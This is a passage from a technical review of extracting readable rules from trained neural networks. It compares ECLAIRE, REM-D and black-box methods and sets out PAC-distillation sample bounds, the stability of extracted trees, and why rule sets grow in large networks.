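ECLAIRE then puts the rules from all layers into one set. If five input rules describe a premise with four conditions, the set grows by five rules instead of 625. ECLAIRE describes each premise directly in terms of the inputs, so approximation errors don't accumulate from layer to layer. The layers are also independent, so a computer can process them in parallel.

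Not every hidden layer helps ECLAIRE. In the XOR network, the premise "layer-2 unit ≤ −0.37" holds exactly when switches A and B match. Predicting this from A and B is as hard as predicting XOR, so a greedy tree learner fails again. The premise "layer-1 unit ≤ 0.22" holds only when both switches are off, which is much easier to learn because either switch being on makes it false. ECLAIRE therefore benefits most from layers whose units compute simple intermediate steps.

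With C5.0 as the tree learner, the running time of ECLAIRE is O(dN³m), where:

- d is the number of hidden layers
- N is the number of training examples
- m is the largest number of activations in any layer, including the input layer

The N³ comes from fitting up to N + 1 C5.0 trees per hidden layer, each of which takes O(N²m) time. The first tree is fitted to N examples and has at most N leaves, so it gives at most N premises, and ECLAIRE fits another tree for each premise. The total is O(N³m) per layer and O(dN³m) for d layers. In the worst case, doubling the number of layers doubles the running time, while doubling the number of examples multiplies it by eight. For 1,000 examples and three hidden layers, ECLAIRE fits at most 3,003 trees, compared with about a billion for REM-D.

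ECLAIRE and REM-D both classify an input by majority vote, choosing the class with the most rules that the input satisfies. A rule such as "if temperature > 80, then alarm" doesn't guarantee an alarm whenever the temperature exceeds 80, because the input may also satisfy two rules for "no alarm". An assessor therefore can't judge a rule in isolation, even when it is short and clear.

### Comparison with black-box extraction

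Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with earlier methods on six tasks. Their black-box baseline, PedC5.0, fits C5.0 rules to the network's outputs on the training inputs. For each task, they split the data into five parts, tested on each part after training on the other four, and averaged the results.

| Task | PedC5.0 fidelity | PedC5.0 rules | REM-D fidelity | REM-D rules | ECLAIRE fidelity | ECLAIRE rules |
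|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 53.0% | 1 | 88.2% | 3,337 | 91.4% | 87 |
| Tumour receptors | 93.0% | 22 | 92.3% | 1,573 | 94.7% | 48 |
| Tumour type | 89.3% | 13 | 89.4% | 71 | 89.4% | 30 |
| Gamma rays (MAGIC) | 85.4% | 58 | 81.1% | 3,617 | 87.4% | 396 |
| Neutrinos (MiniBooNE) | 94.1% | 151 | 87.3% | 1,183 | 94.6% | 1,485 |
| Letters | 60.3% | 468 | 4.0% | 13,144 | 55.7% | 1,219 |

All these figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tried several values for the minimum number of examples in a tree split and reported the one that did best on the test data.

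The XOR task had 1,000 examples, each with ten inputs between 0 and 1, and the label was the XOR of the first two inputs after rounding. PedC5.0 found no useful test and returned a default answer for every input, so its 53.0% fidelity was no better than chance. ECLAIRE took four seconds and rarely used the eight irrelevant inputs. REM-D took two minutes, and many of its rules depended on irrelevant inputs. These rules could mislead an assessor about which inputs the network uses.

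The size of the REM-D rule sets for XOR also varied widely between the five runs, with a standard deviation of 6,281 rules, compared with 16 for ECLAIRE. Shams and colleagues had suspected that some trained networks were harder to interpret than others. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues instead attribute the variation to the multiplication of rules, which magnifies small differences between trees. For example, replacing each of four conditions with five rules produces 625 rules, while replacing each with ten produces 10,000.

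On most of the other tasks, ECLAIRE gained little over the black-box baseline, PedC5.0. MiniBooNE has 130,065 examples, and its network has five hidden layers. ECLAIRE took 49 minutes to reach 94.6% fidelity with about 1,485 rules, while PedC5.0 took 87 seconds to reach 94.1% with 151. A reader would have to study about ten times as many rules for half a percentage point more fidelity, which is hardly more than the variation between runs. ECLAIRE would lose about as much fidelity if it used only half of the training data.

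ECLAIRE did worse than the baseline on letters, which has 26 classes. With so many classes, each premise holds for only a few examples, and tree learners perform poorly on such unbalanced data. When ECLAIRE also treated the raw inputs as another hidden layer, its fidelity rose to 64.7%, slightly above the baseline.

The choice of tree learner mattered much more than using the hidden layers. Switching from C5.0 to CART, another standard algorithm, raised the fidelity of black-box extraction on letters by 25 percentage points, to 85.2%. ECLAIRE, which uses the hidden layers, reached 85.3% with CART. ECLAIRE with the raw inputs reached 88.8%, but needed about 4,800 rules instead of 1,094.

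Even this last gain may not come from information in the hidden layers. ECLAIRE combines several rule sets by voting, and voting usually improves decision trees because their errors partly cancel out. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compare this effect to random forests, which combine many trees. To separate the two explanations, they would have had to compare ECLAIRE with a similar number of black-box rule sets combined by voting. Their black-box baseline was also weaker than it could have been because, unlike TREPAN, it generated no new inputs.

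The XOR result also depends on the tree learner. Trieu and Son fitted a decision tree from WEKA, a machine-learning toolkit, directly to the data for the same XOR task and got 84.4% accuracy. PedC5.0's complete failure is therefore partly due to a weakness of C5.0. They also found ECLAIRE less reliable on networks with one hidden layer, where its accuracy ranged from about 65% to 99.5% between parts of the data.

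But when Trieu and Son made the label depend on the XOR of three inputs instead of two, the WEKA tree's accuracy fell to 52.3%, while their own layer-based rules were between 80.7% and 83.4% accurate. Hidden layers therefore help when the tree learner does poorly on the inputs alone, and otherwise they may add little. An assessor rarely knows in advance whether they will help. Black-box extraction took less than 90 seconds on every task in the table, so it makes sense to try it first, with more than one tree learner, and to use the hidden layers if fidelity is low.

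These experiments provide little evidence about large networks. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues say ECLAIRE can handle large architectures, but their deepest network, the MiniBooNE one, has only 248 hidden units and about 17,500 weights and biases. The tumour networks have about 130,000 weights and biases, nearly all of which connect the 1,000 or so inputs to the first hidden layer. A language model with a billion parameters is more than 7,000 times larger than the tumour networks.

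### Newer layer-based methods

*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules from one hidden layer, chosen by the user, instead of working through every layer. For each class, it finds the units whose activations best separate that class from the others with a single threshold. It then fits a decision tree to the resulting true-or-false conditions and describes each condition in terms of the inputs. Only a few units need a description, so the rule sets stay small.

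On MAGIC, where the task is to distinguish gamma rays from other cosmic radiation, Geng and colleagues report 90.8% fidelity for NEUROLOGIC with six rules. They list ECLAIRE at 87.4% with 392 rules, and CGXplain, a method from 2023, at 91.5% with about seven. PedC5.0 had reached 85.4% with 58 rules in the 2021 experiments. These results suggest that hidden layers can help more than the ECLAIRE experiments indicated, and that a much smaller rule set would have been enough. On XOR and tumour receptors, however, ECLAIRE was slightly more faithful than NEUROLOGIC.

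The fidelity figures for ECLAIRE in this comparison are identical to those from 2021, including the standard deviations, so the methods may not have been applied to the same trained networks. The figures for rule length are also not comparable. Geng and colleagues give an average of 263 conditions per rule for ECLAIRE on XOR, but this appears to be the total for all 87 rules, which had about three conditions each in the original experiment.

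Trieu and Son avoid the multiplication by not merging the rules. Their system, xDNN(ASP), keeps a separate group of rules for each layer in a logic program, and a solver computes the output for a given input. The program grows only in proportion to the size of the network, but a reader has to trace each decision through conditions on hidden units, such as "layer-2 unit ≤ −0.37". Trieu and Son acknowledge that the program may be hard to inspect by eye, but software can analyse it. In one experiment, this analysis showed that only a few hidden units mattered, and a new network with 10 hidden units instead of 128 was just as accurate.

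Their evidence for fidelity is weaker than it appears, because they compare only the accuracies of the rules and the network. In their best XOR result, the rules were 94.0% accurate and the network 96.3%, so the two could agree on anywhere from 90.3% to 97.7% of inputs.

*Bern2Edge* (2026) describes a method for networks whose hidden units use activation functions made from Bernstein polynomials. The network learns the shape of these functions during training, and the method derives candidate rules from those shapes instead of fitting trees to recorded activations. This could suit a developer who plans for rule extraction from the start, but an assessor can't apply it to a finished network with ordinary activation functions.

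## How much data extraction needs

Both black-box and layer-based extraction need inputs to run the network on. A developer who trains a network and then extracts rules from it needs data for three purposes:

- labelled examples to train the network
- unlabelled inputs to extract the rules
- fresh unlabelled inputs to measure the rules' fidelity

Only the examples used to train the network need correct labels from an outside source, because the network itself labels the examples used for extraction. If people label traffic lights by hand, 100,000 training images are expensive, but another 100,000 for extraction cost little more than the recording. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes a typical split for networks that control a group of communicating agents. The researchers fitted decision trees to 100,000 situations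 from 1,000 runs of the task and measured fidelity on another 20,000. Situations from the same run resemble each other, so such a fidelity figure is trustworthy only if the test situations come from runs that were not used to fit the trees.

The network labels any input, even random noise, so its outputs don't show which inputs occur in use. Someone has to record those inputs or generate realistic ones, and TREPAN's generator failed to produce realistic inputs for the boiler. Covering rare conditions, such as a traffic light in fog at night, can be expensive even though nobody has to label the images.

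### PAC-distillation

In *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024), Boix-Adserà worked out how many inputs extraction needs in principle. The theory adapts probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a standard theory of learning from examples that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984.

In PAC-learning, the learner receives inputs x₁, …, xₙ, drawn independently from an unknown distribution D, and their labels f(x₁), …, f(xₙ). It knows only that the function f belongs to some class F. In PAC-distillation, the algorithm receives the same inputs and also f itself. If f is a network, this means its weights. Both kinds of algorithm have to return a model g from a target class G, such as decision trees, with a small error:

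error(g) = Prob[g(x) ≠ f(x)], for x drawn from D

In distillation, this error is one minus the fidelity. An algorithm (ε, δ)-distils F into G with n samples if, for every f in F and every distribution D, the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each extraction has at least a 95% chance of giving rules with at least 99% fidelity.

The algorithm may also run f on inputs that it generates itself. These don't count as samples, so n counts only the inputs that someone has to record from operation. Distillation never needs more samples than learning, because the algorithm can compute the labels with f and then run a learning algorithm on them. But it still has to determine which inputs are common under D and translate weights into rules.

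The guarantee applies only to the distribution the samples came from. Boix-Adserà leaves open how many more samples distillation would need if that distribution later changed.

### Why a few hundred inputs can be enough

F is perfectly distillable into G if distillation is possible for every ε and δ above zero. Boix-Adserà proves that in this case ⌈log(1/δ)/ε⌉ samples are enough, where log is the natural logarithm. For 99% fidelity with 95% confidence, that is 300 samples. Raising the fidelity to 99.9% takes about 3,000, while raising the confidence to 99.9% instead takes only 691. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network, the number of features or the kind of rules.

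The idea of the proof is easiest to see for a network that accepts or rejects strings of 0s and 1s, with finite automata as the target class:

1. Draw 300 strings from operation and note the length of the longest, say 40 symbols.
2. Return an automaton that matches the network on every string of up to 40 symbols. There is always one, because there are only finitely many such strings.

This automaton can be wrong only on strings longer than 40 symbols. The extraction fails if more than 1% of the strings in operation are longer than the longest sample. In that case, none of the 300 samples came from the longest 1% of strings, which happens with a probability of at most 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The general proof replaces string lengths with a growing series of finite lists of inputs, and requires only that the possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

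The algorithm needs samples only to find out which strings occur, because the network supplies the correct output for each. A learner without the network could not succeed with any fixed number of labelled strings, because their labels may give no information about the labels of other strings. If the number of possible inputs is finite, perfect distillation needs no samples, because the target class must then contain an exact copy of every network in F, which the algorithm can return.

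The theorem applies only if the target class contains rules that match the network arbitrarily closely. Rules short enough for an assessor to read may not do so. For example, a tree with 15 tests cannot compute the parity of ten inputs, however many samples are used, because that takes 1,024 leaves. The target class must also stay the same as ε shrinks, so the theorem doesn't cover a developer who accepts larger trees in exchange for higher fidelity.

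Second, the theorem doesn't account for computation. In the example, the algorithm may have to run the network on all 2.2 trillion strings of up to 40 symbols, and the resulting automaton could have billions of states. A small sample complexity therefore doesn't mean that extraction is practical or that anyone could read the result.

### When no readable rule set matches the network

If no rule set in the target class is faithful enough, an algorithm can at best come close to the most faithful one. Boix-Adserà calls this agnostic distillation and requires error(g) to be within ε of the smallest error in G. For example, if the best tree with 15 tests has a fidelity of 93%, ε = 0.02 requires a fidelity of at least 91%.

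Agnostic distillation can need far more samples. Boix-Adserà proves this with a case in which the network always outputs 0 and the inputs come in pairs. Each candidate rule set wrongly outputs 1 for exactly one input in every pair. The best candidate makes these errors on the rarer input of each pair, so the algorithm has to count how often each input occurs, and knowing the network's outputs doesn't help.

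Suppose there are 1,000 equally common pairs, and in each pair one input accounts for 49% of occurrences and the other for 51%. Picking the rarer input with 95% probability takes about 6,800 samples from a pair, or about 6.8 million for all the pairs. The error is then about 0.1 percentage points above the smallest possible. Perfect distillation would need only about 3,000 samples for ε = 0.001. The number of samples in this construction grows with the number of pairs and with 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples it.

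If there are infinitely many possible inputs, agnostic distillation can be impossible with any finite number of samples, as Shalev Ben-David and Shai Ben-David showed in 2011 for a special case of the problem. For learning, the VC dimension indicates how many samples a class needs. It is the largest number of inputs that the models in the class can label in every possible way. Boix-Adserà, following an observation by Fan Chen and Sasha Rakhlin, concludes that agnostic distillation has no comparable measure of how many samples a target class needs.

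Readable rules avoid the impossible cases because they are limited in size, which leaves finitely many candidates when the features are true or false. With 100 such features, there are about 6 × 10^41 trees with 15 tests. By a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality, applied to every tree at once), about 80,000 samples are enough to find a tree within five percentage points of the best, with 95% confidence. A camera can record that many images in an hour, although neighbouring frames are far from independent. Computation is the greater obstacle, because finding the best tree is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general.

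### Recovering a function of a few inputs

Extraction can be efficient when the network has a simple structure. The simplest case is a network with d true-or-false inputs whose output depends on only k of them, which is called a k-junta. Boix-Adserà points out that an existing algorithm can recover such a function exactly, with no samples, by running the network on inputs of its own choice. A simple version works as follows:

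1. Run the network on random inputs until two of them give different outputs.
2. Take the features on which these two inputs differ, and switch half of them in one input to their values in the other. The new output shows which half to search next. With 100 features, at most seven runs isolate one feature that affects the output.
3. Keep the features found so far fixed and vary the others at random. If the output changes, repeat step 2 to find another feature.
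4. When the output no longer changes, run the network once for each combination of the features found, and write the outputs in a table.

If five of 100 features matter, this takes on the order of a thousand runs, and the final table has 32 rows. Learning the same function from noisy labelled examples is much harder. Computer scientists conjecture that the number of operations grows at least as fast as d^k, where d is the number of features and k is the number that matter. In this example, d^k is ten billion.

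Unlike a greedy tree learner, the method has no difficulty with XOR, because it changes features and observes the output instead of looking for a feature that is useful on its own.

However, the network has to ignore the other features on every possible input, including combinations that never occur. Trained networks usually give every feature some weight, so an irrelevant feature can still change the output when the input is near a decision boundary. Step 3 then keeps finding more features, and each one doubles the size of the table. With 30 features, the table has more than a billion rows.

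### Recovering a decision tree from the activations

Boix-Adserà's main algorithm extracts a decision tree from a network that computes one internally. It relies on the linear representation property, which means that a weighted sum of the network's activations gives the value of a useful feature. Let φ(x) be the list of all hidden activations for input x. A feature g has the property if there is a list of weights w such that:

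w · φ(x) = g(x) for every input x, with ‖w‖ ≤ τ

Here ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The limit τ excludes features that can be read from the activations only with very large weights. It also keeps the search manageable, because Boix-Adserà proves that only a limited number of different conditions can be read with small weights.

For a decision tree, the features are the conditions along each path from the root. If the tree first tests A and then B, they include "A is on" and "A is on and B is off". The algorithm needs all of these conditions to be readable from the activations, and a perfectly accurate network may not satisfy this. Take a network for XOR with two hidden units:

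- h₁ = max(0, A − B)
- h₂ = max(0, B − A)

The output h₁ + h₂ is always correct, but both units are 0 whether the switches are both on or both off. So no weighted sum of h₁ and h₂ can represent "A is on and B is on", although every decision tree for XOR has a path with this condition.

When the property does hold, the algorithm can find the tree in two phases. The search phase collects candidate conditions:

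1. Start with the empty condition, which is true of every input.
2. Extend it by one feature, either on or off. With 100 features, this gives 200 candidates.
3. For each candidate, fit a weighted sum of the activations that predicts whether the condition holds. This fit is called a linear probe. Discard the candidate if the probe predicts poorly.
4. Extend each remaining condition by another feature and repeat until the conditions are as long as the tree is deep.

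The surviving conditions include all the paths of the tree, and usually others too. In the assembly phase, the algorithm uses sampled inputs to estimate how often each condition holds and which output the network gives when it does. It finds the best small subtree below each condition, combines these into larger subtrees, and continues up to the root. Unlike a greedy learner, it compares complete subtrees, so it can choose a test that is useful only together with the next one.

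The search phase uses random combinations of features, so only the assembly phase needs inputs from operation. The number of inputs it needs grows polynomially with the size of the tree and 1/ε, but only with the logarithm of the number of features, d. The running time is polynomial except for a factor that grows as a power of 2^r, where r is the depth of the tree. This factor disappears if all combinations of features are equally likely. Under the same conjecture as before, learning the tree from labelled examples would take time that grows as a power of d^r. For 100 features and depth 5, 2^r is 32 and d^r is ten billion.

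Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on networks trained to compute random decision trees over 100 true-or-false features. The test used five trees at each depth from 2 to 5, with one five-layer network per tree. The networks needed 100,000 labelled examples, or a million for depth 5. Each probe used 1,000 random inputs for fitting and 10,000 for validation. In this experiment, the algorithm kept a set number of the best conditions at each step instead of using a fixed threshold.

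| Tree depth | Conditions kept per step | Average number of probes | Share of all possible probes | Inputs classified correctly (range over five trees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2,141 | 10.7% | 100% |
| 3 | 50 | 18,341 | 1.4% | 100% |
| 4 | 10 | 6,023 | 0.009% | 74–88% |
| 4 | 200 | 93,519 | 0.15% | 100% |
| 5 | 10 | 7,930 | 0.0003% | 69–81% |
| 5 | 200 | 131,617 | 0.005% | 94–100% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 539,362 | 0.02% | 97–100% |

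When the algorithm kept enough conditions, it recovered nearly every tree while testing only a tiny share of the possible conditions. If the activations had contained no information about the paths, such a narrow search would almost certainly have missed them. The probes used far fewer inputs than training had, and those inputs needed no external labels.

The experiment doesn't show that the method would work on networks in practical use. Each network had learnt a small tree because its training data came from one. All combinations of features were also equally likely. A network that classifies images may not compute anything close to a small decision tree. Boix-Adserà considers decision trees almost certainly insufficient for language models, partly because the models memorise too much information for a small tree to hold.

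### An extension to graph algorithms

Some functions have a short description but no small decision tree. One example is whether a path of at most two steps connects two given points in a road network. Le and Weber (2026), in *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*, prove that no decision tree of polynomial size can answer this question. But a simple repeated rule can answer it by marking the starting point, twice marking every point with a marked neighbour, and then checking whether the other given point is marked.

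Le and Weber therefore extract a decision tree for the rule that each point applies in every round. The result is a simple graph neural network, in which each point of a graph repeatedly updates its state from its neighbours' states. Their version of the linear representation property is more demanding because, for each path in the tree, the activations must represent the result of running all the rounds with that path alone as the rule.

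The method needs polynomially many samples, but its running time contains a power of 2^(nrl) for n points, trees of depth r and l rounds. With six points, depth 2 and six rounds, 2^(nrl) is about 5 × 10^21. Le and Weber therefore claim efficiency only when the numbers of points and rounds are fixed and the trees are shallow.

They tested a faster approximate version on graphs with six points and six rounds. At depth 2, the original network was 100% accurate, but the extracted rules were only 74% to 76% accurate. At depth 3, the rules reached 90% to 91%, although 100% was possible. Considering every candidate condition at depth 2 did not improve accuracy, so the narrow search did not cause the shortfall.

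The linear representation property may not have held in these networks. The average squared error of the probes on test data was 0.21 at depth 2 and 0.33 at depth 3. Since each feature is either 0 or 1, always guessing 0.5 would give an error of 0.25. The probe errors were much lower at depths 4 and 5, but the networks at these depths were only 78% to 89% accurate. Also, long conditions may rarely be true, in which case always guessing 0 would give a low error too. A probe's error is therefore informative only when compared with that of a constant guess, and an assessor should ask for both.

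### Extracting rules from part of the training data

The theorems cover ideal algorithms or networks with a special structure. For the practical methods, the evidence comes from experiments that repeat an extraction with less data. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did this with ECLAIRE on the neutrino task, MiniBooNE. Using half of the training inputs reduced fidelity by at most half a percentage point and roughly halved both the running time and the number of rules.

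The result shows that ECLAIRE had more data than it needed on this task. But half of this training set is still about 52,000 inputs, so the result does not show that ECLAIRE would work with a few hundred. The smaller rule set is also easier to study, because it has only about half as many rules.

Zilke gave DeepRED 10%, 25%, 50% or all of the training data. Fidelity clearly improved between 10% and 25%. On two of the tasks, however, more data often made no difference or lowered fidelity, while the black-box baseline benefited from it more often. Zilke had expected DeepRED to improve with more data and left it to future research to explain why it often did not. The comparison includes only runs that finished within the time and memory limits, and the runs that exceeded the time limit all had large training sets.

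Parity was the exception, because there the fidelity of DeepRED depended strongly on the amount of data. The exact rules for eight inputs came from 59% of the possible combinations, but DeepRED still produced reasonable rules from 29%. Zilke uses a smaller network, with four inputs in two pairs, to show how few combinations can be enough if they are the right ones:

| Input | XOR of the first pair | XOR of the second pair | Parity |
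|---|---|---|---|
| 0011 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1101 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1000 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0110 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each pair takes all four of its possible values, and so does the pair of results. DeepRED can therefore learn each XOR completely from four of the 16 possible inputs, provided the network has separate hidden units for the XORs.

In all these experiments, the methods extracted rules from the network's training inputs. This is convenient, but it gives the extraction method few examples of the errors that an assessor wants to find, because networks usually make fewer errors on their training examples than on new inputs. New inputs from operation would include more of these errors, and labelling those inputs with the network takes almost no effort.

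### Whether a second extraction gives the same rules

Suppose a developer extracts a tree from a network that raises boiler alarms, and the tree tests temperature first. An assessor repeats the extraction with a different sample and gets a tree that tests pressure first. Both trees can have 95% fidelity if temperature and pressure rise together in the boiler. But they explain the alarms differently, and at least one may be misleading about what the network would do if the pressure sensor failed.

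In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) measured how many inputs it takes to extract the same tree every time. They extracted trees from random forests, but their method uses only the model's outputs, so it would work for a network too. It generates inputs by adding small random changes to real examples. Before each split, it estimates the probability that a new sample of inputs would lead it to choose a different split. If this probability is too high, it generates more inputs, up to a fixed limit.

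In a simulation with five features, Zhou and colleagues extracted a five-level tree from the same forest 100 times at each of three limits on inputs per split (10,000, 100,000 and one million). The trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of new inputs on average, whatever the limit. But all 100 trees had the same structure only when the limit was one million. This was an easy case, because the data came from a process that was almost a decision tree.

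They also applied the method to an 88-question questionnaire for diagnosing severe depression, using answers from 836 people. The extracted tree uses at most five questions per patient and agrees with the forest in 90% of cases. Even with up to 500,000 generated inputs per split, 14 of 100 extractions gave a different tree from the most common one. These inputs were all variations on the same 836 people's answers, so they could make the tree more stable but not more representative of future patients.

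Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, extended the test to other kinds of model, including rule lists. They compare whole candidate models instead of single splits. Let d be the difference in average error between the best candidate and a competitor on the sample, and σ the standard deviation of this difference from input to input. To keep the probability that a new sample reverses the order below α, the sample size n must satisfy:

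n > 2Z²σ²/d²

Z depends on α and is 1.645 for α = 5%. Suppose two trees have fidelities of 95.0% and 94.8%, and on 4% of inputs exactly one of them matches the network. Then d = 0.002 and σ² is about 0.04, so the formula gives about 54,000 inputs. If the difference were 0.02 percentage points, the formula would give 5.4 million. About 1,800 inputs are enough to measure a fidelity of 95% to within one percentage point.

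Any of the good trees will give high fidelity, but a stable explanation requires extracting the same tree each time, which becomes harder as the competing trees get closer in fidelity. When the best two are equal, no sample is large enough to choose between them reliably. Zhou and colleagues therefore set a maximum sample size and accept the best candidate at that point, although this makes the explanation somewhat less stable. They also limit the size of the trees, because larger trees can have many more structures.

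Two trees with similar fidelity can still behave differently. If each disagrees with the network on 5% of inputs, they can disagree with each other on up to 10%. An assessor can extract several trees from different samples and examine the inputs on which they disagree, since at least one tree must differ from the network on each of those inputs.

Stability also does not guarantee fidelity. A method that allowed only one rule would produce "always ductal" in every extraction from the tumour data, but that rule does not describe how the network recognises lobular tumours. A method with a systematic weakness can likewise make the same mistake every time.

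How much stability matters depends on how the rules are used. As the 2018 study points out, a tree that replaces the original model explains its own decisions, even if chance determined its structure. But if an assessor uses the tree to learn how the network works, a conclusion such as "the network relies mainly on temperature" is justified only if it recurs in repeated extractions.

More inputs reduce only the variation that comes from sampling. Zhou and colleagues distinguish this from uncertainty in the original model, which would have been different with other training data. An assessor approving one finished network can ignore this second source of variation. But each time the developer retrains the network, the rules may change however many inputs are sampled, so the developer has to extract and test them again.

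## Why rule sets grow or lose accuracy in large networks

Sampling more inputs makes extraction more stable, but it cannot produce a short and faithful rule set if none exists. Such a rule set is less likely to exist for larger networks because rules with simple thresholds fit slanted boundaries badly, hidden layers spread each feature over many units, weak inputs can matter together even if none matters alone, and errors add up from layer to layer.

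### Slanted boundaries

Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 that outputs class 1 when x1 + x2 > 1. A single unit with two equal weights can compute this. The boundary is a diagonal across the unit square, and rules that compare one input at a time with a threshold can follow it only in steps:

1. Divide the square into n vertical strips of width 1/n.
2. The diagonal falls by 1/n within each strip. Make a horizontal cut at half that height and assign class 1 to everything above the cut.
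3. The cut and the diagonal enclose two small triangles, in which the rules are wrong. Each has an area of 1/(8n²).
4. The n strips contain 2n triangles, so the total error is 2n/(8n²) = 1/(4n).

Each strip needs one rule. With five strips, the second rule is "if x1 > 0.2 and x2 > 0.7, then class 1". Inputs that satisfy no rule get class 0. Shifting the cuts can reduce the error slightly, to 1/(4n + 2) at best.

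The same construction works for three inputs and the boundary x1 + x2 + x3 > 1.5, with small square columns instead of strips. If all inputs are equally likely, it needs the following numbers of rules:

| Error | Rules for two inputs | Rules for three inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | about 20 |
| 1% | 25 | about 480 |
| 0.1% | 250 | about 47,000 |

In this construction, reducing the error by a factor of ten multiplies the number of rules by about ten for two inputs, by 100 for three and by 10^(d−1) for d inputs. The network stays tiny, and an oblique rule with a single condition describes it exactly. Curved boundaries cause the same growth, and even oblique rules can only approximate them.

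### Features spread over many units

Distributed representations create slanted boundaries inside the network, even where the underlying feature has a simple threshold. Suppose features F and G take values between 0 and 1, and two hidden units have activations u = F + G and v = F − G. The layer still contains all the information about F, because F = (u + v)/2. But the condition "F > 0.5" becomes "u + v > 1", a diagonal boundary that no single threshold on u or v can replace.

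If the network spreads a feature over 100 units, the decision boundary depends on a weighted combination of all 100. A rule that mentions only a few of the units loses accuracy, and one that mentions all of them is hard to read. M-of-N rules are shorter, since one 50-of-100 rule replaces about 10^29 conjunctions. But they weight every unit equally, and the reader still has to consider 100 conditions that mean little individually.

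Layer-based methods such as DeepRED need several threshold rules for each slanted condition at every layer. Substituting one layer's rules into the next then multiplies the number of rules.

### Weak inputs that matter together

Suppose a unit has one strong input, A, with a weight of 5, and 100 weak inputs, each with a weight of 1. All inputs are true or false, and the unit switches on when the weights of its true inputs add up to at least 53. If each input is independently true half the time, the rule "on if A, otherwise off" matches the unit in 69% of cases.

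Adding ten of the weak inputs to a rule that tests only A raises the best possible fidelity to just under 70%. Adding 50 raises it to about 79%, and only a rule with all 101 inputs matches the unit exactly. Any search that penalises length will therefore tend to stop at the rule that tests only A, because the next few conditions add almost no fidelity. That rule is wrong in almost a third of cases, and an assessor could conclude from its shortness that the unit depends only on A.

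### Errors that add up between layers

If a method extracts rules for each layer separately, each layer's rules take their inputs from the rules for the layer below. Suppose an output rule depends on nine hidden units, and the rules for each unit have 95% fidelity. If the errors are independent, all nine conditions are correct for only about 63% of inputs (0.95^9). Some of these errors don't change the output. A 3-of-9 rule, which requires at least three true conditions, still holds if six are true and one of them is wrongly marked false, but a conjunction of nine true conditions fails if any one is wrongly marked false.

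Sharing thresholds between rules can also reduce accuracy. The best threshold for dividing a unit's activations into "on" and "off" depends on which unit in the next layer the rule describes. As Odense (2019) explains in *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, a connected set of rules for the whole network needs a single threshold for each unit, so some rules have to use a worse one. ECLAIRE avoids both problems by describing hidden conditions directly in terms of the inputs, but each description then has to cover several layers of computation.

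### A search for short rules in each layer

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, measured how short and how accurate rules can be in each layer of a network. They looked for one M-of-N rule per hidden or output unit, with conditions on the units that feed into it:

1. Choose the threshold on the unit's activation that gives the most information about the class the network predicts. The unit counts as on above this threshold.
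2. For each incoming unit, choose the threshold that gives the most information about whether the target unit is on. If the connecting weight is negative, negate the condition.
3. Sort the conditions by the size of their weights, largest first.
4. For every N and every M up to N, test the rule "at least M of the first N conditions hold". Also test the rules "always on" and "always off".
5. Return the rule R with the lowest loss.

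The loss combines error and complexity:

L(R) = E(R) + βC(R)

E(R) is the share of sampled inputs on which the rule and the network disagree about the unit, or one minus the rule's fidelity. The parameter β sets how heavily the search penalises complexity. C(R) depends on the rule's length when written out as conjunctions, which is M × (N choose M) conditions, or 2 × 3 = 6 for a 2-of-3 rule. Odense and d'Avila Garcez divide the logarithm of this length by the logarithm of the largest possible length for that number of inputs, so that C(R) lies between 0 and 1.

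Sorting by weight makes the search feasible. A unit with 128 inputs has 2^128 possible sets of conditions, but the sorted search tests only 8,258 rules.

Odense's thesis gives an example from the first layer of a network that classifies pictures of clothing. The unit receives a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. The last four columns give the loss, which follows from the error and complexity, for different values of β:

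| Rule | Error | Complexity | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-6 | 0.061 | 0.227 | 0.084 | 0.129 | 0.288 | 0.742 |
| 2-of-4 | 0.077 | 0.138 | 0.091 | 0.118 | 0.215 | 0.491 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.110 | 0.130 | 0.199 | 0.397 |
| 1-of-1 | 0.330 | 0.000 | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.330 |

As β increases, the best rule changes from 3-of-6 to 2-of-4, then 2-of-3, and finally a single condition. Cutting the rule from six conditions to three adds only four percentage points of error, but cutting it from three to one adds another 23.

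### Results by layer

For the main experiment, Odense and d'Avila Garcez trained three networks on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Each had two convolutional layers, a layer of 128 units and an output layer with one unit per digit. They trained all layers together in two networks, one with the activation function ReLU, max(0, s), and the other with tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. In the third, they first trained the hidden layers as part of an autoencoder to reconstruct the image, then trained the output layer separately.

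The researchers gave each rule the network's true activations from the layer below, so errors could not accumulate across layers and the results describe each layer on its own. Even so, they found no rules both short and accurate for the hidden layers of the ReLU and tanh networks. The layer of 128 units had the worst results. The error stayed high at every level of rule complexity.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez attribute this mainly to weak inputs that have a significant effect only together. The 128 units also have a linear activation, with no natural point at which they switch on, so any single threshold may summarize them poorly. Rules for the tanh network could be much shorter than those for the ReLU network with little loss of accuracy. The researchers suspect that units in the tanh network have fewer weak inputs because tanh levels off.

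The output layer was much easier to describe. Odense's thesis covers six networks, including three small ones without convolutional layers:

| Task | Fidelity, β = 0 | Fidelity, β = 0.1 | Complexity, β = 0 | Complexity, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (Olivetti) | 100% | 99.9% | 0.03 | 0.024 |
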